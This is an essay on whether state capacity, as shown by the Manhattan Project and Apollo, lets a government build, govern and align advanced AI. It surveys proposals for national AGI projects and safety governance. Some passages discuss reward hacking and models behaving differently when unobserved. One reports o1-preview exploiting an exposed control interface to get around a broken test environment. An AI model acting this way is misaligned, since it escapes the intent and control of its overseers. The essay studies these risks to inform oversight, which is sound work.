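# Whether State Capacity Enables Governance of Advanced AI

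## What state capacity means, and the argument from past state programmes

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, through its money, staff, knowledge and authority. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some governments collect taxes, run schools and fight wars more effectively than others. It has entered the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) partly because the United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project and landed people on the Moon through the Apollo programme. Some people conclude from these successes that a capable state could both build very powerful AI and keep it under control. Critics reply that building a technology and governing it take different abilities, and that making an AI system do what people intend is a separate problem from both.

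Some of this disagreement is about what "capacity" and "control" mean. Each term covers several things, and a state can have one of them while lacking another.

### State capacity in political science

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two senses in which people call a state powerful in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of things that rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to "penetrate civil society, and to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann's example is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed when the victim is nearby, though anyone out of her sight is fairly safe. In a modern democracy, roughly the reverse is true. Elected leaders cannot have their enemies killed, but the state taxes income at source, stores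 information about everybody and can enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its territory.

The current idea of state capacity descends from Mann's concept of infrastructural power. Mann did not think despotism increased this power. He judged that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for their despotic powers, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. He also observed that capitalist democracies are strong against individuals and weaker groups but feeble against dominant ones, which matters for AI because large companies build it. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power runs both ways between the state and firms, and that in wartime it can serve despotic ends.

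In *Bringing the State Back In*, Theda Skocpol (1985) argued that this kind of power rests first on stable control of a territory, loyal and skilled officials, and plentiful money. She thought money was the best single indicator of that power, because a state can turn it into staff, subsidies, programmes and political support. Skilled officials are harder to obtain. A state does best when the ablest graduates, including those with technical training, regularly choose government careers and stay in them. A country that did not establish this pattern by the start of the industrial era finds it difficult to create later.

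Her main lesson, though, is that capacity varies from one policy area to another. She took it from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, who noted that one state may build an efficient transport network and fail to reform its medical system, while another does the opposite. Her work with Kenneth Finegold gives an American example. After the First World War the US Department of Agriculture had experts, plans and practical experience that the rest of a weak federal government lacked, and it used them to design the farm policies of the New Deal. Those policies then strengthened a lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which captured much of farm policy after 1936. A state can therefore lose capacity in an area when its own policies there strengthen an interest group.

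In an earlier essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Skocpol stressed that what a state can do about a large corporation also depends on the balance of resources between them. She pointed to Alfred Stepan's study of Peru's military government, whose dealings with foreign investors had turned out differently in sugar, oil and manufacturing. For each industry, Stepan examined how committed the government was to a clear goal, what technical skill it had, whether it could monitor the firms, how much investment money it controlled and where it stood internationally. An analyst could use most of the same list to study a government's dealings with its AI companies.

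Francis Fukuyama's *What Is Governance?* (2013) adopted Mann's concept of infrastructural power and defined governance as "a government's ability to make and enforce rules, and to deliver services", whether or not the government is democratic. Fukuyama deliberately left out the government's goals and treated governance as execution, so a dictatorship can be well governed and a democracy badly governed. He granted that separating execution from goals is difficult in extreme cases, since nobody wants to count ruthlessly efficient concentration-camp guards as a sign of good government. He took capacity to consist of resources and the professional quality of officials. Like Skocpol, he insisted that it differs by function, region and level of government, which is one reason he distrusted single scores for whole countries.

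Fukuyama added a second dimension, autonomy, meaning how much discretion political leaders leave to officials. With too little autonomy, officials are paralysed by rules. Too much is also dangerous, and his examples are the armed forces of Imperial Germany and of Japan before the world wars, highly capable organisations that took over foreign policy from politicians. He would give more capable officials more autonomy, up to a point.

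Scholars who replied to Fukuyama often complained that he focused too much on governments and ignored governance by private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013). That is a large omission for AI. In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, Allan Dafoe defines governance to include the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, including those that arise outside government. Good governance of AI could therefore depend on more than state capacity.

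### Building, governing and aligning

One part of a state's capacity to deal with a new technology is building capacity, the ability to organise people, money and industry to produce a working technology. A government shows some building capacity when it gets a motorway bridge designed, paid for and opened to traffic.

Governing capacity is the ability to see what people are doing with a technology, set rules for it, enforce them and correct mistakes. Restaurant hygiene inspectors, for example, need to know which kitchens exist, get inside them, recognise a dangerous one and close it, but they don't need to be able to cook. Somebody also has to notice when the rules themselves fail to prevent an outbreak.

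Alignment is a different type of task. It means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is watching. A shepherd training a dog faces a small version of this problem. The dog has to leave the lambs alone at night, after the shepherd has gone indoors, and breeding a faster dog does not help with that.

Writers on state capacity often have one of these abilities in view and not the others. Fukuyama's definition covers rules and services and leaves out invention, so it mostly describes governing. Zhenyu Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, is mostly concerned with building. Wang compared how the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore have responded to the race for "sovereign AI", a country's capacity to develop AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and companies. The study lists four capacities that the race pushes states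 to strengthen:

- extractive capacity, to raise capital, data and other resources from society;
- coercive capacity, to direct industries and government agencies by means other than the market;
- delivery capacity, to coordinate the parties involved and supply public goods such as research networks;
- informational capacity, to collect and analyse what officials need to know for good decisions.

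Wang treats all four as determinants of competitiveness in developing AI. A regulator would want them too, informational capacity most of all, but a state could be strong in all four and still have no working rules for the AI systems it helped create.

### Four senses of control

"Control" causes more confusion than "capacity" because people use it for at least four things: custody (who holds the object), command (who may order its use), spread (who else gets it) and behaviour (whether it does what its operators tell it to).

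A state can have some of these kinds of control over a nuclear warhead and lack others. Suppose the warhead sits in a bunker guarded by the host country's soldiers, while an ally's government keeps the codes that arm it. The host has custody but not command. Now suppose one state holds both the warhead and the codes, but a physicist in its weapons laboratory passes the design to a rival. The state still has custody and command, but it has lost control of spread. Or suppose no secret leaks, but a wiring fault makes the warhead explode when a crane drops it. The state had custody and command and had prevented spread, but it did not control how the warhead behaved.

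The same four senses apply to an AI system, with some changes. Custody means holding the computers and the system's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it works. Command means deciding who may give it instructions and for what purposes. Spread includes theft of the weights, which are an easily copied file, and somebody else independently training an equally good system. Behaviour, which in a warhead depends on fuses and switches, becomes the problem of alignment. AI researchers usually mean this last sense when they speak of the "control problem". Dafoe describes that problem as getting human intention to control what an advanced AI does, with alignment as one aspect of it.

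Two people can agree on every fact about a state's past programmes and still disagree on whether the state "kept control", because one may be thinking of guards and launch codes and the other of spies or accidents.

### The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme

The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb, begun out of fear that Germany might build one first. President Franklin D. Roosevelt gave it tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran it and produced two possible fuels in case one failed, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. A test in New Mexico succeeded in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. The project ended in 1946, when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. Deborah Stine's study for the US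 Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts the cost at $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, against an original estimate of roughly $148 million for the years to 1944. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Because turnover was very high, Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimated that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945.

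The Apollo programme aimed to land Americans on the Moon and return them safely, and thereby make the United States pre-eminent in space. Congress decided to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. Stine dates it from the 1960 to the 1973 fiscal year and gives its cost as $19.4 billion, including $6.4 billion for the Saturn V rockets; the total is about $98 billion in 2008 dollars. A commonly quoted estimate of the peak workforce is about 400,000 people, most of them employees of contractors. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, and five more landings followed, the last in December 1972.

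The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both crash programmes, meaning large, urgent and centrally directed efforts to reach one technical goal. At their peaks each took about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product, and the Manhattan Project took 1 per cent of federal spending against Apollo's 2.2 per cent. Private firms did much of the work in both. Most of the people counted in the Manhattan Project's employment figures were contractors' staff, and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, is barely visible on Wellerstein's graph beside the construction and operating crews at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Secrecy also helped the Manhattan Project, but it reduced oversight. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department in effect unlimited funding while, according to General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, they still knew nothing about it.

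### Frontier AI and the task of alignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, though the boundary is vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and its introduction notes that people often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. Companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Much of the argument over state control is about what they may build later: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it.

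This arrangement differs from the one in 1942, when the government set the goal and hired the firms. Wang notes that dominant technology corporations control so much digital infrastructure that governments often have to partner with them to carry out policy.

Alignment is a separate task from capability because of how developers train AI systems. They adjust a system's weights over enormous amounts of text and many practice tasks until its scores rise. A score records whether the output satisfied the marking process, not how the system produced it. A system that writes software gets the same score whether it passes the tests by solving the problem or by exploiting a gap in them. Alignment is the work of getting the honest solution, including in situations that training never covered.

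Dafoe reports that some experts expect this to be difficult, and he argues that failures will grow more dangerous as systems become more powerful. He suggests that readers who find a disobedient machine far-fetched start with the older problem of keeping corporations, armies and political parties in line with the public they are meant to serve. He writes that societies have only patchwork solutions to this problem, and that these fail from time to time, sometimes catastrophically. Fukuyama's German and Japanese militaries would fit this description, as very capable institutions that caused trouble for the societies they were meant to serve.

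### The argument in premises

According to the argument from precedent, a state could build and control advanced AI because past state programmes built powerful technologies. Stated in full, the argument has five premises.

1. States have built powerful technologies.
2. They kept control of them.
3. Success in such programmes carries over to new ones.
4. AI is like the earlier technologies in the respects that matter.
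5. Today's states have the capacity that the task requires, or can regain it.

If all five premises hold, a state could build advanced AI and keep it under control. Without the premise about past control, the other four would support only the conclusion that a state could build it, which is compatible with almost any view of whether the state should try.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's premise that states have built powerful technologies, but all its other premises are in dispute. Stine, who doubts that the two programmes make good models for energy policy, still calls them success stories.

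Whether states kept control depends on which of the four senses above is meant, and both sides can cite the nuclear record after 1945. Apollo is less relevant because the technology was primarily for the government's own use.

Skocpol and Krasner's point about uneven capacity gives doubters a reason to expect that success in one programme may not carry over to another. Believers can answer that the same federal government managed both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, two very different undertakings, within a generation. Stine's comparison with energy research is the usual cautionary case. From 1974 to 2008 the United States spent about $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology, more than on either programme, but observers generally regard the large effort of the 1970s as less successful. Stine attributes the difference partly to goals. A bomb or a Moon landing is one concrete target,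 whereas energy policy pursued diverse supplies, commercial viability and environmental protection together, and its products had to sell in a market.

People divide along similar lines over whether AI resembles these programmes in the relevant respects. Politicians and commentators have called the AI competition the next space race, which Wang thinks is exaggerated but not baseless. Both involve national rivalry, urgency and great expense. Dafoe, on the other side, describes AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the computer than to a weapon. Such technologies spread through the whole economy, and their peaceful and military uses are hard to separate, which makes arms control especially difficult. AI systems' behaviour also raises questions that have no obvious equivalent in either earlier programme.

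Wang finds that all four governments in the study are building capacity in response to the race, which suggests that states can still do this when their leaders feel pressed. Fukuyama gives another reason for hope. He distinguishes what a state could raise in taxes from what it chooses to raise, and in both world wars the United States showed that it could tax far more heavily than it does in peacetime. But he also warns that a government cannot make its civil service more professional easily or quickly. A government can raise money within a budget year, but it needs longer to recruit the trained officials whom Skocpol considered so hard to attract and keep, and AI companies now compete for many of the same people.

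## The view that a state able to build AI could also control it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that only a government could keep the most advanced AI under control in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In one chapter, *The Project*, he forecast that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the government to be late and "hamfisted" about AI, as it was about the atomic bomb. He recalls that after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and that in 1941 the responsible American committee ignored for months a British finding that a bomb was inevitable.

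Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that leaving superintelligence to startups is about as sensible as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He concedes most of the failings that critics attribute to federal agencies, so to answer him they also have to show that private companies would do better.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

He assumes that superintelligence will be a weapon before it is anything else. He writes that it would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Most of his argument depends on this assumption. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that if AGI turns out to be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of different products, a government could keep its military secrets without taking over the whole industry.

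If the premise holds, the next question is who may give the system orders. In a private laboratory it would be the chief executive, and Aschenbrenner thinks that a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. Democracies settled long ago that elected governments command the armed forces, and he sees no reason to exempt superintelligence, the most powerful weapon of all. He adds that the US armed forces could already seize power, but the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries. AI companies' special governance structures, he writes, collapsed at their first test, apparently a reference to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

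His next reason is espionage. On the current course, he argues, China could steal the weights, and no private company could stop a foreign intelligence service that made the theft its top priority. Protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside secure facilities, and physical defence of the data centres. He thinks this reason is sufficient on its own. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge reported the same weakness in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The research organisation RAND grades protection of weights on five levels, and Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. This is good evidence that AI companies need the state's help with security, but weaker evidence that the state should direct their research, since a government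 can guard a contractor's secrets without running its laboratory.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety is mostly about time. If American developers were several months ahead of everybody else, they could "spend some of our lead" by pausing to make one system safe before they trained the next. Competing companies would all have to agree to pause, and any company that carried on would put pressure on the rest to do the same, whereas a single project could decide to wait.

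He considers regulation too slow for the same task. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. Safety standards that take years to pass through a bureaucracy would be useless then. The work would be "more like fighting a war", with the situation changing every week. In his example, ambiguous measurements of a system's alignment leave its developers wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Somebody has to decide within days, on poor evidence, and he wants that person to answer to an elected government. He grants that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so this part of his argument depends on his forecast of rapid progress.

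The project he describes could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture between the government, AI companies and the firms that own the data centres, rather than a nationalised industry. He notes that it would be far more privatised than nuclear weapons, since private firms make weapon components but may never possess an assembled warhead. Civilian uses would return to the companies once the dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used its experience of building bombers to develop the 707 airliner. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project and should know about this one.

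Aschenbrenner mainly forecasts that the government will take over AI development, and he says that whether the result will be good is an open question. He is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at handling the intelligence explosion, but he thinks the alternative is closer to "praying for the best". He also complains that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. He claims that no other institution has a better chance of controlling superintelligence, but he stops short of claiming that a state able to build it could therefore control it.

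### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress five months later, on 19 November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission delivered its annual report (condensed in the *2024 Executive Summary*). The commission advises Congress on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the first of the 32 recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

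Racing and acquiring are both matters of building capacity. The Commission defined AGI by its abilities, as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet that definition and still ignore its operators' instructions. In its chapter on *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the Commission argued that the country that leads in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. The recommendation gives a goal and a reason for hurry but does not explain how the government would keep an AGI obedient once it had one. On the day of publication, a freelance journalist disputed even the reason for hurry, calling the evidence for a race "threadbare" in The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*.

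### Other versions of a state project

Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, took the Commission's recommendation as evidence of growing interest in such a project and asked what it would require. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. They treat security, control of the system's behaviour, and oversight as separate problems that could arise in quick succession. A project might protect its weights from theft while its system remained dangerously hard to steer. Solving both problems would still leave a handful of people holding enormous power.

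The Harrises are much franker about AI behaviour than the Commission was. Twelve current or former researchers at leading AI companies told them that alignment specialists usually put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence between 10 and 80 per cent. These are opinions from private conversations, and the range is so wide that it mostly reflects how little anyone knows, but the Harrises take them seriously. They want the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to sign off jointly on risky training runs, and a full-time official with real technical knowledge to report warning signs directly to the head of the project. They also want public money for control research, because companies have little commercial reason to fund the kind that superintelligence would need. They remain "optimistic that control can be solved well enough", mainly because talented people are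 working on it.

Matt Chessen of RAND and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they instead propose the Apollo program, which was civilian and public and trained a generation of engineers. They worry mainly about public trust. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it, partly because of its association with the bomb. A secret military AGI project would invite the same suspicion. It could also start a construction race that China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, might win.

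Chessen and Martell's programme would spread AI through the economy, promote civilian uses such as health care, explore alternative technical approaches, fund safety and security research, build a national data infrastructure, increase the energy supply, and pursue diplomacy with China. Only the safety research bears directly on whether a system does what people intend, and they value it largely because accidents would destroy public trust. They also favour openness, whereas Aschenbrenner demands secrecy. They think efforts to keep AGI knowledge secret will probably fail, so the United States would lose little by giving up secrecy.

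Belfield's version would be a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies, roughly as the United States and its partners developed the F-35 fighter. The US government would make the final decisions, but it would have to consult the others, and they could leave. He ranked this arrangement against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven properties.

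| What the project should be | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical to set up | Private | National | Allied |
| Protected from theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Widely accepted as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Cautious about deploying untested systems | Allied | National | Private |
| Free of harmful racing | Allied | Private | National |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | Allied | Private | National |
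| Hard for its owners to misuse | Allied | Private | National |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says the debate is far from settled. Still, they are a problem for supporters of a national project. He ranks it best on security, as Aschenbrenner would, but worse than the private companies on misuse and on the risk of provoking other states. He expects an allied project to be safer partly because the partners would have to show each other evidence, so it would be harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret. The weaknesses of an allied project are feasibility and the risk of spies, and the Manhattan Project's most important spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a British citizen.

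The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for state control from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs" while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He first criticizes a bill that Anthropic has promoted. By his account, it would let regulators step in only if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. He complains that nobody outside the companies can tell whether they are building an "extinction machine" or exaggerating to raise their share price.

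Ackerman is concerned with who commands AI and for whose benefit. His argument does not depend on how competent the federal government is, and he could be right about ownership even if Aschenbrenner is wrong about China. But a change of owner would not make a model more obedient, because the engineers and training methods would initially be the same.

Milder proposals share this aim. According to HeadTopics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the major AI companies and to use its shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Kim Sung-jae describes calls for "golden shares", which would give governments a veto when public safety is at stake. Adam Thierer argues against any such control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control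 of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Building governance into the project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most direct attempt to design rules for a centralised project, meaning one effort under government direction. It takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project, but proposes seven features intended to make one less dangerous.

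She begins with information, because the technical staff will see trouble before the leadership does. They would report every quarter, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, the US government's system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to an independent panel anonymously, through a surrogate. These measures are meant to ensure that when junior researchers know about a danger, the people who could act on it know too.

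The second feature is the power to stop a training run. Any member of the technical staff could halt one at once, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line, so a dangerous run would not continue while managers argued. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The President could also order a halt. The person who carries out these orders would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but accepts some of that risk.

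Stopping in an emergency is not enough, since a model can look harmless in tests and misbehave later. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore adds checkpoints before training, between its main stages, before staff use the model internally, and before the model receives new permissions. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. Without a convincing case, the project would not proceed.

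The third feature she wants is a board to judge these cases, made up of civilian technical experts with binding legal powers from Congress, similar to the commissioners who regulate American nuclear power. The Manhattan Project is a cautionary example. Its Interim Committee heard from four physicists, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. A board with binding powers would mean that the officials who most want to win the race are not the only judges of whether it is safe to continue.

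Two more teams would hold the board accountable. Auditors would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked, to guard against superficial fixes. Risk monitors would have the sole job of estimating the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that nobody skews an estimate to justify a decision already made.

She also proposes an intelligence division, separate from the builders, to track China's progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup inside the project. She wants it kept separate because several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Another group, perhaps at a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow down, since without verification both sides might want to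 stop but not dare to.

The last feature covers AI systems that do AI research. The board would limit their authority and how much they could speed up the research. If research ran 30 times faster, human supervisors might need 30 times as many hours to check it, and without a limit they would approve work they did not understand.

Centralisation would help with some of this. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse read it, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single national project could have one set of thresholds and no domestic rival to justify lowering them. But she says that researchers cannot yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and that a project following her rules would have to delay AGI until they could. Such a project might well stop before it reached the goal Congress had funded.

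### Whether the system obeys

A chain of command establishes who may give an order, but it doesn't ensure that the recipient carries out the order as intended. Armies partly solve this problem with training, discipline and courts martial, which work because soldiers are people who have careers and families and fear prison.

The Harrises describe a small example of this gap. Testers gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of text from a sealed software environment, but a fault stopped the environment from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new environment that printed the answer. OpenAI had custody of the model, and command was intact because its staff had given the order, but the model reached the goal by a route nobody had intended. The result would presumably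 have been the same if the Secretary of Defense had given the order.

A bill in Congress would give the government emergency powers to order companies to throttle or shut down dangerous AI, but those powers might not be enough to control it. According to HeadTopics, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing company Apollo Research, thinks no technical measure currently guarantees that a kill switch would work, especially if a model had copied itself onto other machines.

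Very obedient AI systems would weaken the chain of command, as disobedient ones would. Aschenbrenner trusts the American state partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, and the record he relies on comes from institutions full of people who could refuse orders. But he also observes, in a footnote about chief executives, that a coup would not need employees' cooperation once AI had replaced most of them. Nor would a president need that cooperation if most soldiers and analysts were AI. The Harrises see this problem too, and warn that a political appointee who ran the project for four years could hold more power than any leader in history.

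Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence obey, but defenders of a state project can reasonably reply that it would have more time to find out. The Harrises argue that a longer lead over China gives researchers more time to develop the tools. Belfield expects a project with a clear lead to be under less pressure to skip testing. Although a chain of command does not make the AI safe on this view, it allows somebody to order a halt that every American developer has to respect, which no company can do today.

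I find this the most persuasive part of the case, but it depends on having a lead, and the Harrises say the United States has none until it secures its laboratories. The project might also shrink whatever lead there is. Everyone they consulted agreed that China would notice the project's enormous energy use, and they expect Beijing to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort. Leaders would also have to choose to wait. In Aschenbrenner's example of the three-month delay, the intelligence report that makes a pause risky would also tempt them to skip it. Even if they did wait, the extra months might not be enough to solve alignment.

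### The forecast and events so far

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essays' forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, unlike most of the political ones. The companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated the trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence, to start a project.

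Washington has become more involved since then, though mainly as a regulator and a possible shareholder. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account, reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. If that account is right, a government can exercise control over a frontier model that it neither built nor owns. In September six companies signed a White House commitment, which the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* describes as "voluntary and nonbinding".

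In October President Trump said "I might" when an interviewer asked about taking government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. As CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* explains, his precedent is the government's 9.9 per cent holding in the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. A similar stake would bring the Treasury some money but give officials no say over what an AI model does.

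A takeover is also becoming more expensive. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic is preparing a stock market listing at a valuation near $2 trillion. In 2024, Belfield already thought full nationalisation very unlikely because of the cost, the lawsuits and the government's lack of recent practice at running anything so large. Private investors have also taken on much of the spending. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts the yearly commitments to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, at roughly $100 billion, about what the Manhattan Project or Apollo cost at its peak, scaled to today's economy.

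Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project could still come true by the end of 2028. He expected a shock to bring the government in, such as a frightening demonstration or proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated the AI companies, and he recalls how quickly Washington moved in March 2020 once the pandemic was undeniable. The forecast is also easier to fulfil than it sounds, because he would count a defence contract like Lockheed Martin's as a government project. Such a contract could leave most decisions about training and testing with the companies.

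## The view that building, governing and aligning are separate abilities

Critics of the argument from precedent make two claims that need separate support. The first is that a state able to build a powerful technology may still be unable to govern it. The evidence for this comes mostly from history and public policy research. The second is that a state or company able to build a powerful AI system may still be unable to align it. The evidence for this comes from how AI systems work.

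Either claim could be true while the other is false. If researchers found a reliable way to make AI systems do what their users intend, a fraudster's system would help with the fraud, and a government that could not see who was running such systems would struggle to stop it. If nobody found such a method, a government with inspectors in every large data centre and courts that enforced its rules quickly could still forbid companies to train systems that nobody knows how to align. That country would govern AI well without having aligned AI of the most powerful kind. Someone who defends a state project by refuting one claim still has to answer the other.

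### The Moon and the ghetto

An older form of the critique, from the United States in the 1960s, concerns poverty. On the eve of the Apollo 11 launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and a group of poor black families met Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, and told him the money would be better spent on feeding people. Paine replied that poverty "makes the Apollo program look like child's play", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon*. He said NASA would call off the launch if doing so would solve those problems.

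Other officials were more hopeful. The missile and space programmes excited policy makers so much that they tried to apply the same top-down planning and budgeting to the "urban crisis", von Hoffman writes in a paper for Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies. The economist Richard Nelson put the contrast between the Moon landing and the country's failure to solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods into the title of his book *The moon and the ghetto* (1977). The landing was never evidence that the country could solve those problems, because the two tasks differ in kind. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) noted that medicine can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, but societies have made little progress in how they educate children. He explained this difference using the idea of an innovation system, roughly the firms, universities,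 agencies and rules through which a field produces and adopts new methods.

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had already given a more detailed explanation in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966). He called the great government technology programmes "relatively simple" in two respects. Only a few people had to be convinced. President Kennedy decided almost alone to go to the Moon, and an engineer who had agreed to work on the bomb did not have to decide again before every experiment. Success was also easy to recognise, since a hydrogen bomb either goes off or does not. Failure was clear too, though it cost about $1 billion to establish that a nuclear-powered aircraft was too difficult to be worth pursuing. Social problems exist because many people behave in ways that harm society, so solving them means persuading many people to change.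 Success is also harder to recognise, since nobody can say exactly when a city has been renewed enough.

Frontier AI development meets both of Weinberg's conditions fairly well. A few executives or officials can decide to train a larger system, and engineers can measure whether it does more than the last one. Governing AI meets the conditions less well as it requires cooperation from more people. Rules about training the largest systems need the cooperation of a few companies, whereas rules about use need millions of people to keep behaving differently. Alignment meets the first condition better than the second. A few laboratories could do the work, but nobody has a test of success as clear as the atomic bomb test in New Mexico, because a system that behaves well under observation may behave differently without it.

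In 1966 Weinberg concluded that because people are so hard to change, engineers should look for technological fixes that make change unnecessary. One of his examples was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had made large wars too dangerous for leaders to start. Anyone who hopes that alignment research will make AI regulation unnecessary is hoping for a fix of this kind.

### Nuclear power and permanent institutions

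Within a few years Weinberg was warning that nuclear energy needed lasting institutions as well as good engineering. He gave the warning in a 1971 lecture in Philadelphia, which *Science* printed in 1972, and repeated it in a 1995 sequel, which appeared in Japanese as *社会制度と原子力* ("Social institutions and nuclear energy"). He said nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy in the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. In return they asked for "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to (quoted in Nuclear Green, 2010).

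*Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) explains why the institutions had to last. A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, and a reactor of the same size will contain as much in 500 years, so somebody competent has to be in charge for as long as people use nuclear power. Weinberg compared this with the Dutch dikes, which dedicated professionals had maintained for about 1,000 years. He conceded that nobody can guarantee such permanence, and recalled that Hitler had also expected his Reich to last 1,000 years.

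His argument for vigilance was partly arithmetic. The best-known American estimate put the chance of a meltdown at 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year. For a world with 100 reactors, that means

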